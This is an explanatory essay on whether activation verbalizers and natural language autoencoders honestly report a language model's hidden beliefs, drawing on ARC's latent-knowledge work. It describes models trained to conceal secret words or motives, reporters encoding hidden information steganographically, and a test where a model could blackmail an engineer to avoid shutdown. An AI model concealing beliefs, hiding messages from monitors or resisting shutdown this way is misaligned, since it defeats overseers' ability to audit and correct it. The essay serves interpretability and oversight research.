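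The effect was clearest with models trained only on the word game, in which they give hints about a word without saying it. An oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for oracles trained on a model that hid a different word and 35 percent for oracles trained on a model that hid the same word. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on the "moon" model did the reverse.

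The missing word was still present inside the oracle. Bersia and Gaintseva switched off the oracle's additional weights in one group of layers at a time, and switching them off in layers 18 to 23 made the word much more likely. The oracles had apparently learned not to output something they represented, as we would expect from the argument about label errors.

But the oracle could have done this without becoming a human simulator. A word that influences every activation equally doesn't help to predict which answer is right, so the oracle may have learned to ignore it. The oracle from the original model reached 94 percent even though its labels didn't reward naming secrets either, which counts against a strong version of the argument. Some of that success came from the hints, which could have let it infer the word, although the average also covers replies on unrelated topics. For models trained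 to refuse outright, all the oracles did worse and differed less. The experiment supports the claim that labels can teach a verbalizer to leave out what they never mention, but it doesn't show that labels usually produce a simulator.

#### Answers from the target model itself

A developer can address the source of the problem by taking answers from the target's behavior. Karvonen and colleagues suggest improving their data by collecting text that the original model generates. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B with a newer mix of training tasks. Predicting responses given without prior reasoning makes up 20 percent of the mix, and predicting the next step of a chain of thought makes up another 5 percent. The rest is split equally between questions about users and context prediction on web text.

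If the target model wrote the responses used as labels, they accurately show what it would say, and an oracle that answers from the text alone will get some of them wrong. These labels work well for ordinary ignorance, such as the mistaken belief about the river, but they make concealment worse. In the museum example, the retrained model calls the painting genuine whenever anyone asks, so training on its replies would teach a verbalizer to report that it believes the painting is genuine. Such labels reward a verbalizer for repeating what the target says, which is an improvement over text inversion only when the target is candid.

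### Why translation might be easier to learn

The argument for translation is that the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, so it already has the target's concepts and later layers that turn them into words. If an activation contains the judgment that a sentence is false, the copy may need only a small adjustment to report it, whereas a simulator has to recover the sentence and judge it again.

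Some of Karvonen and colleagues' results are consistent with this account. On all three kinds of secret, oracles trained only on LatentQA data, a small part of the full mixture, scored within the margin of error of the best earlier methods that use a model's internals. Such a small dataset could hardly have taught them to interpret activations from scratch, so it probably connected abilities that the copy already had. In another comparison on Qwen3-8B, Karvonen and colleagues kept the total at 400,000 examples but replaced labelled questions with context prediction for 60 percent of them, and most scores improved. Context prediction includes direct practice in text inversion, which evidently doesn't stop an oracle from learning to read other things.

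However, starting as a copy also helps the simulator. A trained language model is already good at predicting what other writers would say about a text, and an AI labeler's answers are probably easier to predict than most people's. The copy can also reason about text as soon as it has recovered some text to work with. Whether translation keeps an advantage depends on how much additional work each reporter needs. ARC considered two versions of that question, one about complexity and one about computation time.

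#### Complexity

A human simulator has to contain the whole human model of the world and a procedure for inference in it, whereas a direct translator needs only the functions that link human concepts to the predictor's. Adding a penalty for complexity to the training loss might therefore favor the translator. Christiano and colleagues also consider training a separate reporter for each narrow kind of question, such as where the diamonds are. The translator would then need only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need the entire human model.

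Their counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's complexity depends on the human model, so it stays the same as the predictor grows, but the translator's may increase without an obvious limit. They imagine a reporter that counts the people in a room. If the predictor represents the room as solid objects, the translation is fairly short. It gets longer if the predictor represents the room as molecules, and longer still with atoms and then fields. At some point simulating a person is simpler than translating, even for this one question.

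Developers make a verbalizer by fine-tuning a copy of an existing model, so the relevant complexity is that of the change from the original copy. This weakens ARC's hope, because the verbalizer already contains something close to the labeler's model, and a penalty on the change would not count it. It also weakens the counterexample, because the verbalizer already contains the target's concepts too, and a larger target comes with a larger copy. The low-rank adapters that developers use for most oracles limit the size of the change, but a small change could plausibly produce either reporter. Complexity therefore gives no clear reason to expect translation from a verbalizer, and even less if the target's concepts are far from any words the verbalizer has learned.

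The Alignment Research Center's prize results include a related proposal to train reporters for a series of gradually more capable predictors, penalizing only the difference between each reporter and the next. Translation may be the simplest option for the first, weak predictor. After that, updating a translator should be easier than replacing it with a simulator. Developers could do the same with verbalizers for successive versions of a model.

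The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of representing the world. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules, a predictor might first track individual cells and later begin to track gliders, small patterns that move across the grid. Even if the predictor relies on the new method only slightly at first, the reporter needs a whole new translation for it, and simulating a human may be the simpler addition. If so, the reporter would translate some of the predictor's knowledge and simulate a human's answers about the rest. Verbalizers might likewise translate familiar concepts well and rely on the text for anything new. A gradual series is still worth trying, but the developer would have to test each new verbalizer on the knowledge its target has just acquired.

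#### Computation time

Christiano and colleagues see more promise in limiting computation. To answer a single question, a simulator has to work through the human model, whereas a translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. The lookup takes more computation when the predictor is larger. If the predictor's net has 10 trillion nodes, answering almost any question may mean consulting a great many of them. But a larger predictor has also done more inference that the translator can reuse, so the translator could still need less computation than the simulator.

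This fails if the training questions are too easy. If a simulator can answer all of them with a modest, fixed amount of computation, the growing amount that translation needs will eventually exceed it. Extremely hard questions don't help either. If the scene contains an encrypted message, for example, neither reporter can say what it means, so asking about it doesn't distinguish them. The training set would need problems that the predictor has solved and that a simulator could solve only with a great deal of computation, and no other shortcut could save the simulator as much time as translation would. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out such a dataset and leave it to further research. They would also accept a partial success, in which the reporter with the lowest loss computes the direct translation internally but doesn't always use it to answer. They think the hardest part of the problem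 would then be solved.

Verbalizers already have a limit on computation, because a language model produces each token in a fixed number of layers. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, an activation from the middle layer is the result of 18 layers of computation. An oracle that receives this activation after its own second layer has 34 layers left before it must answer "yes" or "no". If a simulator needs 18 of them to repeat the target's reasoning, 16 remain for recovering the text. With an activation from layer 27, seven would remain. This count is crude, since a model can do several things in one layer and may repeat the reasoning in fewer layers than the target used, but it suggests that the usual middle-layer setup leaves enough layers for simulation.

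The questions are also too easy. Once the text is known, it takes little reasoning to decide whether a review is positive or a verb is in the past tense. Longer answers further loosen the limit on the oracle's computation, because it can spread its work over many tokens. A developer who wanted this limit to favor translation would therefore use activations from late in the network and ask for one-word answers to questions that the target needed most of its layers to settle. The limit is the most credible reason to think labelled training could favor honesty, but existing datasets make little use of it.

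### Labelers who know what the reader cannot see

ARC's report also considers labels that an outside observer could not supply. In one strategy, a trusted person operates the SmartVault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the examples. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator uses number 9. An observer considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer will contradict the operator's label, while a direct translator will agree with it if the predictor has noticed the trick.

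LatentQA has a similar arrangement when it masks the control instruction, because o1-preview is given that instruction but the later user message doesn't contain it. To score well, a verbalizer has to find information in the activations that the message lacks, rather than recover only the message and guess.

The labels do seem to have this effect. Pan and colleagues gave a verbalizer only the activations of the user's message and asked about the persona that a hidden system prompt had assigned to the model. It beat GPT-4 by 10.8 percentage points, although GPT-4 could read both the message and the model's reply. In one example, the system prompt told the model to pretend to be Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. When the user asked for a sentence with the word "antidote", the model wrote about a codebreaker and encryption, which would suit Alan Turing equally well. When asked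 for the model's most famous discovery, the verbalizer answered with information theory.

ARC's counterexample is a reporter that makes better inferences but still uses only human concepts. It acts like an observer who checks all 100 weaknesses, so it finds number 9 whenever the predictor does, and training on the operator's labels no longer penalizes it. It fails later, when a more capable AI exploits a fact missing from the human model, such as a quirk of transistors that corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to people.

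The corresponding verbalizer recovers the hidden instruction from the traces it leaves in later activations, and then answers as o1-preview would. In the earlier notation, the recovered text x̂(h) now includes the instruction, but the formula is still the human simulator's. The Shannon example fits this reading, because the name was in the system prompt. Such a verbalizer would give wrong answers when the target's state doesn't follow from any instruction. For example, the system prompt might ask for impartial financial advice when training has inclined the target to promote one company's products. The labeler would know the whole prompt but have no reason to suspect this bias.

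Labels from a better-informed labeler are useful because they rule out a verbalizer that reads only the visible message. They don't favor an honest verbalizer over one that also reads the hidden message. For that, the labeler would have to know something about the target model that none of the model's input reveals.

### Training on model organisms

Model organisms can provide such labels, because a developer who has planted a belief in a model knows the right answer even when the text suggests otherwise. So far, developers have mostly used these models to test verbalizers, but they could also train verbalizers on them, with the planted belief as the label.

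In the worked example, each planted case that contradicts the text would give the translator the same advantage that each label error gives the simulator. With 10 errors in the original data, 11 planted cases would make the translator's total loss lower than the simulator's. But a third verbalizer, a hybrid, reports planted beliefs for visibly altered models and answers from the text for all others. The table shows what happens if the developer adds 100 planted cases to the 1,000 original items and then tests all three verbalizers on 200 beliefs that a model acquired naturally.

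| Verbalizer | Mean loss on the 1,000 original items | Mean loss with 100 planted cases added | Natural beliefs reported correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 0.056 | 0.052 | 200 of 200 |
| Human simulator | 0.010 | 0.428 | 0 of 200 |
| Hybrid | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 of 200 |

The planted cases heavily penalize the plain simulator, but the hybrid has the lowest loss and is useless on the cases that matter. The hybrid is plausible because Bersia and Gaintseva's probes may have worked by recognizing the altered copy, and a verbalizer could presumably detect the same signs of alteration.

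The Alignment Research Center describes a proposal it calls training in simulation. If developers could build realistic simulated worlds, they would know the truth about everything in them and could label it correctly. But a predictor trained only on simulations would probably be less capable than one trained on the real world. The main worry is that if the training data included both, a reporter might translate honestly in the simulations and simulate a human everywhere else. Preventing this would take a wide range of simulations that closely resemble reality, which the Center considers prohibitively difficult at present. AI could help build them, but developers would then have to elicit the latent knowledge of the AI that runs the simulation.

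Training the verbalizer on model organisms avoids the loss of capability, because only the verbalizer needs to train on them and the target can be any model. But planted beliefs still differ from natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues point out that their test models differ from the original in only a few kinds of behavior, while realistic post-training changes a model in richer ways. A planted belief may also be a poor label if the model has learned to write about something without believing it.

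A developer can make the hybrid's task harder by asking altered models some questions about beliefs that nobody changed, and by planting some beliefs that agree with the text, so that the alteration doesn't reveal the answer. The developer should also plant beliefs in several ways and reserve one method for testing. Success on that method would be real evidence of transfer, since a hybrid that had learned the signs of the other methods should fail, but it would only show transfer between artificial beliefs. Even so, training on varied model organisms is more promising than having better-informed labelers read the text, because only the first approach rewards a verbalizer for reporting a belief the text contradicts.

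### Labels of graded quality

Another proposal in the Alignment Research Center's collection uses a series of labelers, H(1) through H(N), each more careful than the one before. A reporter that learns how judgments change along the series might extrapolate to the truth. For a verbalizer, H(1) could see only the last message, H(2) could read the whole prompt, and H(3) could also study the target's behavior in other conversations.

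The reporter may extrapolate only to some H(M), a labeler better than any in training that still misses certain kinds of tampering. If simulating H(M) is simpler and faster than translating, nothing in training favors the translator. Developers can tag each label with its place in the series so that the reporter has to learn how judgments depend on the labeler's quality. But the reporter may then learn how the actual labeling process depends on the tag. It would have no sensible answer for a tag that this process could never produce, such as one for a labeler who is always right.

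Adding AI assistants to the series helps only with what the assistants can explain. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model might cost far more to train. Similarly, assistants that could teach a labeler everything the predictor has learned could be much more expensive than the predictor.

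Harris and colleagues have tested the tagging idea, though not on verbalizers. They add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt and, when the model is in use, describe a better evaluator than any in training. In one experiment, they trained a model to judge simple sums and rewarded it for agreeing with the user even when the user was wrong. Each prompt included the evaluator's suggestibility, which ranged from 33 to 100 percent. When they later set this figure to 0 percent, the model endorsed wrong answers 21.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 47.9 percent for models trained without the descriptions. The 21.6 percent average combines six training runs in which the model learned to use the description well and three in which it did not.

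In the other experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted answers, each with a description of its slant, and then asked it for unbiased answers. Its answers were even-handed 64.8 percent of the time, compared with 49.8 percent when the training data had no descriptions. The model had scored 82.0 percent before this training, so the descriptions recovered only part of the ability the slanted data had damaged.

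Both experiments require something the model could already do or easily describe. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that a model may tie each description to the real evaluators it knows and disregard one that seems implausible. They expect it to take hypothetical standards somewhat seriously, but are unsure. For a verbalizer, the ideal tag would describe a labeler who knows exactly what the target believes. Labelers who only read text provide no examples of this. A developer could supply some from model organisms, with the tag "this labeler planted the belief", but would then have to test whether the verbalizer applies the tag to models without planted beliefs.

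## Whether training on reconstruction favors honest translation

In the second stage of NLA training, the verbalizer has no written answers to match. Its descriptions earn a reward if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from them, so it gains nothing by copying a labeler's mistakes, and the argument from label errors no longer applies. But a false description might still earn as much reward as an honest one. In 2022, four years before Anthropic published its NLAs, ARC described ways this could happen.

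### A reporter that is useful to another AI

One family of proposals in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest trains the reporter by rewarding it when its answers help a second AI with some task. Entrants suggested tasks such as predicting future observations or protecting sensors from tampering, but most often they had the second AI guess the predictor's activations. An NLA does almost exactly this, with the reconstructor as the second AI. ARC lists 16 individuals and teams as prize winners in this family, more than in any other.

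The human simulator gives the same answers about a vault with a diamond in it and a vault with a hacked camera. The predictor's activations differ between the two, so a second AI that has only the simulator's answers can't guess the activations well. The direct translator's answers reveal the difference in a form the second AI can easily use.

An NLA lacks some of the conditions that favor honest translation in ARC's version. ARC's reporter also learns from people's answers to easy questions, which tie its words to their ordinary meanings. During reconstruction training, only the KL penalty keeps an NLA's use of language close to what it was before. ARC also thought the strategy was most plausible if the second AI had so little computing power that it could only use simply encoded information. An NLA's reconstructor usually has about two-thirds of the target model's layers, which is enough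 to decode quite complicated text.

Researchers have returned to this design several times. In discussions after ARC's report, one proposal was to have an agent convert its internal state into notes in human-like language while planning, then continue from those notes. The main worry was that the agent would hide extra information in the notes. Roger and Greenblatt's Consistency Lens followed in 2023, and Chalnev's verbalizer for Qwen3-8B in 2026.

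### What a description needs to contain

The text that a target model has read completely determines its activations. The reconstructor consists of the target's own early layers, so if the description simply copied the text, the reconstructor could repeat the target's computation. *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) concludes that reconstruction rewards any text that puts the reconstructor into a similar state, whether or not the text describes the activation. For example, when the target read about Alice giving apples to Bob, the verbalizer described Sarah giving away marbles. The descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Chalnev takes this accuracy mainly as a sign that the training loop works, not that the descriptions are good.

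Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limited copying by training on passages longer than the 500 or so tokens that a description can contain. Their verbalizers sometimes quote whole sentences from the text, but quotations don't dominate the output.

Reconstruction can favor translation when the input text is too long for the verbalizer to repeat. Suppose thirty small cues in a long conversation have led the target model to infer that the user's first language is Russian. The verbalizer can't repeat all thirty cues, but it can state the inference in a few words. If the inference strongly affects the activation, stating it earns a reward that a summary of the conversation's topic would not.

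The verbalizer gets much less reward for stating a conclusion that the reconstructor can infer on its own. In the museum example, developers would normally build the NLA from the retrained model, so the reconstructor would already contain the belief that the Vermeer is a forgery. A description that mentioned only the painting and the east gallery might be enough for it to produce an activation containing that belief. The verbalizer would then lose little reward by leaving the forgery out. This is a serious gap in the case for reconstruction, because the secrets an auditor most wants to find would also be stored in a copy of the target.

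A conclusion may also make up so little of the activation that reporting it barely improves reconstruction. Chalnev took activations from the end of expressions such as "4 * 7 =", and the verbalizer mostly produced numbers like 5, 10, 12 and 15, whatever the answer. A linear probe at the same position always identified the answer's first digit on problems of medium difficulty, so the activation contained information that the verbalizer left out. Kantamneni, who helped develop Anthropic's NLAs, has acknowledged that they handle numbers poorly too.

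One response to invented details is to train the verbalizer to reconstruct the source text from an activation. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) do this in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, and a separate model then answers questions from the reconstruction. Compared with the best earlier method, this recovers up to 17.1 percentage points more of the text's gist and up to 9.3 points more of its detail. An auditor can also inspect the reconstruction. In ELK's terms, however, the system is a human simulator by design, because the answering model sees only the reconstructed text.

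### Rewarding a difference without rewarding the truth

Even when a belief matters for reconstruction, the verbalizer doesn't have to report it truthfully. Suppose the target reads long documents about paintings, and the descriptions have no room for the evidence behind its belief that a painting is real or forged. Half the activations contain one belief and half the other, and the two kinds differ only by a vector of length d. If the descriptions omit the belief, the reconstructor does best by predicting the midpoint, which is d/2 from either activation, for a squared error of d²/4. If they state the belief correctly, this error disappears.

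The reconstruction error is also zero if the verbalizer writes "forged" whenever the target believes the painting is real and "real" whenever it believes the painting is forged, provided the reconstructor has learned the same reversal. The verbalizer could also describe a warm room for every painting the target believes is real and a cold room for every one it believes is forged, and the error would still be zero if the reconstructor had learned that code. The honest convention has an advantage only because both models start out using words in the ordinary way and the KL penalty discourages change.

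ARC found more elaborate codes of this kind. It began with a simpler proposal, to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the state as a *random seed*, an arbitrary number that settles a random choice. The reporter works out which worlds a person would consider possible after watching the footage, then uses the seed to pick one. Its answers vary with the state but have nothing to do with what happened in the vault.

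Asking a second AI to guess the activations makes this harder, since a naive random choice scrambles the information too thoroughly for the second AI to recover. The reporter can instead use what ARC calls simple steganography, hiding information in its choice of synonyms and sentence structure, or following an arbitrary convention when it answers questions on which people have no firm opinion. ARC considered such channels essentially always available, so it gave only honorable mentions to proposals that fail when the reporter uses them.

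Developers can strip out differences in wording and require the answers to be consistent with one another. In ARC's harder counterexample, the reporter gets around both measures by describing a complete and plausible world and encoding the information in details that the observations leave open, such as, in an extreme case, what is happening on the dark side of the moon. If a person watching the vault thinks tampering is possible, the observations leave open many more relevant details, including whether any tampering took place. ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could always encode information this way efficiently, and it awarded prizes to proposals that only this counterexample defeats.

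### Looking for a private code

Training on reconstruction creates pressure toward steganography. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early experiments without a warm start, some NLAs degenerated into garbled text while their FVE went up. The researchers expect the same to happen with enough training even after a warm start, although they haven't seen it in their runs.

The finished NLAs were tested by altering the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. If the verbalizer had hidden information in the wording, paraphrasing should have destroyed it. Paraphrasing, shuffling the bullet points and translating into French reduced the FVE only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow over training. Compressing a description to two or three sentences, or rewriting it to be coherent, reduced the FVE substantially, perhaps more so late in training.

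Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute these larger losses to the removal of information, because the coherence rewrite also strips out contradictory claims. This explanation is reasonable for the short summaries but less reassuring for the coherence rewrite, since contradictory claims about a text can't all be true. If removing them hurts reconstruction, the reconstructor may have been using some false claims, although a description can also contradict itself by listing several continuations that the target represents as possible.

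Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, repeated the paraphrase test on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using an outside model to rewrite the descriptions. The paper measured how far each change to a description moved the reconstruction, as a fraction of the distance between the original reconstruction and the one for an unrelated conversation. The median paraphrase moved it by 2.1 percent of that distance, while shuffling all the words moved it by 15.2 percent. About one paraphrase in twenty moved it by more than 25 percent, and nothing in the text showed which ones would. The rewriting model came from the same family as the NLA, so the two may use language in some of the same ways.

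A private code is also less likely if a reconstructor that wasn't trained with the verbalizer can use its descriptions. Denamganaï reports that Anurin gave one model's descriptions to another model's reconstructor, which undid the equivalent of roughly 20 to 60 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning. An NLA that had risen from an FVE of 0.35 to 0.70 would drop to between 0.49 and 0.63. Part of the loss must come from ordinary differences between the models, so a private code accounts for at most the rest. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses a similar check, scoring descriptions with an independent reconstructor as well as the one trained alongside the verbalizer.

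Together, these results make it unlikely that simple steganography explains most of an NLA's performance. But they provide little evidence about ARC's harder counterexample. If a description names the wrong king, its paraphrase and French translation will name the same king, preserving any information encoded in that choice.

### False claims that survive training

Confabulated details are the obvious place to look for such information. The FVE roughly doubles during reconstruction training, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat. General themes were right more often than specific details. For example, one description correctly identified a passage as being about the history of Korea's Joseon dynasty but named a historical source that the passage didn't mention.

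To test whether the reconstructor relied on false claims, the developers deleted individual claims and measured the change in error. Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the subject increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both patterns held on average but were noisy in individual descriptions, so the change in error is weak evidence of whether any single claim is true.

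A harmless explanation is that the verbalizer fills in unclear details with typical examples and isn't using a code. A wrong Joseon source would still suggest the Joseon dynasty, and a story about Sarah's marbles would produce nearly the same activation as one about Alice's apples. But the reader still gets a false statement, and training barely penalizes it. The developers therefore look for themes and trust a claim more if it recurs across neighboring tokens, because true claims recur more often than false ones.

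Denamganaï found that a false claim does little to worsen reconstruction. In one test, the reconstructor compared the activation with the verbalizer's description of it and with descriptions of other conversations. The verbalizer's description of the activation was the closest in all 320 comparisons. In a harder test, an outside model changed a single claim, such as turning a question about trademark compliance into one about copyright. The original was closer than the altered version only 60.2 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval: 47 to 73 percent).

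The original reconstructions were about 22 degrees away from the true activations, and altering a claim added 0.06 degrees on average. For vectors of length one, the squared error is 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them, so altering a claim increased the squared error by about half a percent. Using a description of another conversation made the squared error about four times as large. Light paraphrases that kept every claim intact added 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much as altering a claim. A small advantage for the truth could add up over a long training run, but a verbalizer can apparently reduce the error more through wording that suits the reconstructor.

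The 60 percent figure may understate how well the reconstructor recognizes truth, because Denamganaï assumes that the original descriptions are true. If only a fifth of the claims were true before they were altered, a reconstructor that always preferred true claims to false ones, and chose at random between two false ones, would also favor the original 60 percent of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). The test therefore can't distinguish a reconstructor that ignores truth from a verbalizer that rarely makes true claims. Either would be bad for an auditor who needs to rely on a particular claim. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still explain it wrongly.

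Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have evidence that descriptions get more informative. They ran five tests with known answers on NLAs for three Claude models, and scores rose as training went on. Some gains were small, such as from 83 to 86 percent on classification for Claude Opus 4.6. They also note that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so a verbalizer could raise its scores just by getting better at text inversion.

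### What the warm start contributes

If reconstruction allows many conventions, which one the NLA adopts depends largely on the warm start. The warm start is also supervised training, and its labels are Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a model would be thinking after reading a text. A verbalizer that learned this task perfectly would recover the text and predict a reader's thoughts, which is human simulation with Claude as the labeler.

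Reconstruction training can correct a verbalizer that starts this way, but only where the correction improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh any added KL penalty. A description of plausible thoughts is often a good summary of the text, so it may already help the reconstructor considerably. The reader can't tell from the phrasing whether training has replaced an imagined thought with a real one, because the verbalizer learned to write both in the same style during the warm start.

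The warm start may also cause some of the confabulation. Claude could quote the text exactly, but the verbalizer had to produce the same quotations from an activation that may not have contained them, which would teach it to invent specific details. The flat rate of false claims fits this explanation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also think it less likely that reinforcement learning directly encourages confabulation.

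Denamganaï describes an experiment in which Zhang and Turner tested the influence of the warm start. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in their warm-start descriptions, which were ordinary for one NLA and full of implausible claims for the other. After reinforcement learning, the FVE was 0.70 for the ordinary NLA and 0.68 for the other. A language model judged 7.6 percent of the ordinary NLA's claims plausible, and 0.7 percent of the other's. Reconstruction training had lowered the ordinary NLA's share from 21 percent.

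Nobody appears to have checked the judge's reliability, and the results may not carry over to much larger models such as Claude. Still, they are the strongest evidence that ARC's harder counterexample applies to NLAs, since two verbalizers can convey almost the same information about an activation through very different claims. Anthropic's developers chose a warm start that resembles honest description, which probably explains much of their NLAs' readability. They acknowledge that it introduces unknown biases, which they tried to limit by using mostly ordinary text, where Claude has no AI assistant's motives to speculate about. They didn't study these biases carefully.

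### Editing a description to change the target

Researchers can also test an NLA causally by editing a description, running both versions through the reconstructor, and adding the difference between the two resulting vectors to the target's activation. This is a form of *steering*, which means changing a model's behavior by altering its activations. If the words have their ordinary meaning for the reconstructor, the target's behavior should change to match the edit.

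Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description of Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers edited the description, replacing the rabbit with a mouse and also replacing related words such as "carrots" and "habit". With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some completions were garbled.

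In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers incurred a penalty, then steered the model at a single token of the prompt. This produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector. The edit didn't contain the word "odd", so it can't have worked by just promoting that word. But the underlying behavior was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

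These experiments show that the reconstructor maps words to activation directions that mean roughly the same thing to the target, which is further evidence against an arbitrary code. The experiments don't establish that the original description was true, because the steering vector depends only on the two texts and the reconstructor. If someone wrote a false description by hand and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", the difference could still steer the target toward a mouse.

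Agreement with a separate method is better evidence for a particular description. In one test, researchers had Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. The verbalizer could have solved the problem itself, but the researchers also traced which internal features influenced the reply. Features for a number ending in 91 were active before the tool ran and had more influence than the tool's result.

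### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues draw their main evidence that NLAs reveal beliefs a model doesn't express from tests of Claude Opus 4.6. For each transcript, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's responses. They counted the transcript as showing awareness of being tested if a language model grader found a reference to being tested in any of the descriptions. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 percent.

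Anthropic reports signs that the model knew it was being tested in 16 percent of cases on a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never voiced suspicion. The figure was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1 percent on ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to the use of their data. The measured rate exceeded 5 percent on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.

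The comparison with ordinary use can't rule out text inversion, because tests and real conversations contain different text. A verbalizer built from Opus 4.6 could recover part of a SWE-bench problem, recognize the benchmark from its own knowledge, and name it. Researchers also rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and measured awareness was equal or lower on all eleven rewritten evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise. Text inversion could also explain this result, because a verbalizer judging more realistic text would be less likely to identify it as a test.

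The researchers also changed the target's activations directly. They computed a vector from the difference between a prompt that told the model it was being tested and a matched prompt that didn't, then added or subtracted it at every layer. Adding it raised measured awareness on all six evaluations and subtracting it lowered awareness, even on tests of academic knowledge where the model never mentioned being tested.

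Text inversion doesn't easily explain this result, since the researchers changed the activations and not the prompt. But they added a representation of testing to the same layer that the NLA reads. The experiment shows that an NLA can detect such a representation when it is present, much as an oracle detected an added pirate vector. It doesn't show that the unaltered model believed it was being tested whenever the NLA's descriptions mentioned a test.

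The NLA can also miss awareness that is clearly present. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, Opus 4.6 voiced suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. One reason is that 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response, but descriptions at tokens right next to the stated suspicion didn't mention it either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend comparing rates between conditions rather than treating a rate as the model's degree of belief. A low rate is thus poor grounds for concluding that a model did not suspect it was being tested.

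### An audit for a hidden motive

The audit of the altered Claude Haiku 3.5 is a better test of translation, because its developers knew the answer and had trained the model to conceal it. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the model and could examine it with various tools. The agent had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited flaws in reward models. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time, according to Anthropic, compared with less than 3 percent for agents without one. Agents without an NLA did no better with other interpretability tools.

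In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read NLA descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. The descriptions went beyond what the model would say, so the verbalizer wasn't just repeating the model's intended reply. An ordinary reader of the recipe would also have had little reason to mention reward models.

However, the developers built the NLA from the altered model, so the connection, like any mention of the invented Oxford study, could have come from the verbalizer's own weights. One test would be to give this NLA the original Haiku 3.5's activations on the same recipes. If the descriptions still mentioned reward models, those mentions would be coming from the verbalizer's weights. Giving the altered model's activations to an NLA built from the original model would show how much a verbalizer can recover from the activations without the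 altered weights.

The experiment does include a partial control. NLAs for a later layer often mentioned the habits but not reward models. If the developers also built those NLAs from the altered model, the NLAs started with the same information about the Oxford study and could also have added it. Their omission of reward models suggests that the mentions at the earlier layer depended on something in that layer's activations. Previous research supports this, since it found a feature for reward-model bias at the earlier layer and none at later layers.

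The secret-word experiments are clearer evidence, because an NLA trained only on the base model sometimes named a word that only one altered copy had learned. Together, the results make it likely that NLAs can translate some hidden knowledge. The knowledge in the audit was more complex than a single word, but its source is less certain.

How much the NLA helped depended on which data the auditor could search. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which included the documents about the Oxford study, did well by searching alone, and the NLA gave them no benefit. Agents that could also search the data from later stages of training mostly looked there for the cause, and an NLA raised their success rate. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual habits that agents found. Instead, it helped them connect a visible habit with a motive, which an auditor who hadn't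 found the relevant documents would otherwise struggle to do.

### Honesty when the target would deceive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer may report honestly even when the target would not, because its training rewards it for conveying everything in the activation. An auditor who asks the target a follow-up question has to trust the target's answer. The verbalizer gets no reward for maintaining the target's deception, and training on reconstruction seems much less likely to teach it to deny a secret than training on the target's replies. In the hidden-motive audit, a verbalizer that started as a copy of a secretive model still disclosed the secret some of the time, which supports this view.

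Training rewards low reconstruction error, which a description can achieve while omitting quite a lot. A fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.7 leaves 30 percent of the variance unexplained. If a concealed belief accounted for 0.1 percent of the variance, reporting it perfectly would raise the FVE only from 0.700 to 0.701. The verbalizer might gain more by describing the topic or grammar of the sentence in greater detail. This is a reason to expect omissions even from a verbalizer with no tendency to deceive, and even when the omitted information could be put into words.

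If a deceptive target represents both the truth and its cover story, training on reconstruction rewards the verbalizer for mentioning both but doesn't require it to say which one the target believes. An auditor who read in one sentence that a painting was genuine and in another that it was forged would have reason to investigate, but could not tell which statement the target believed.

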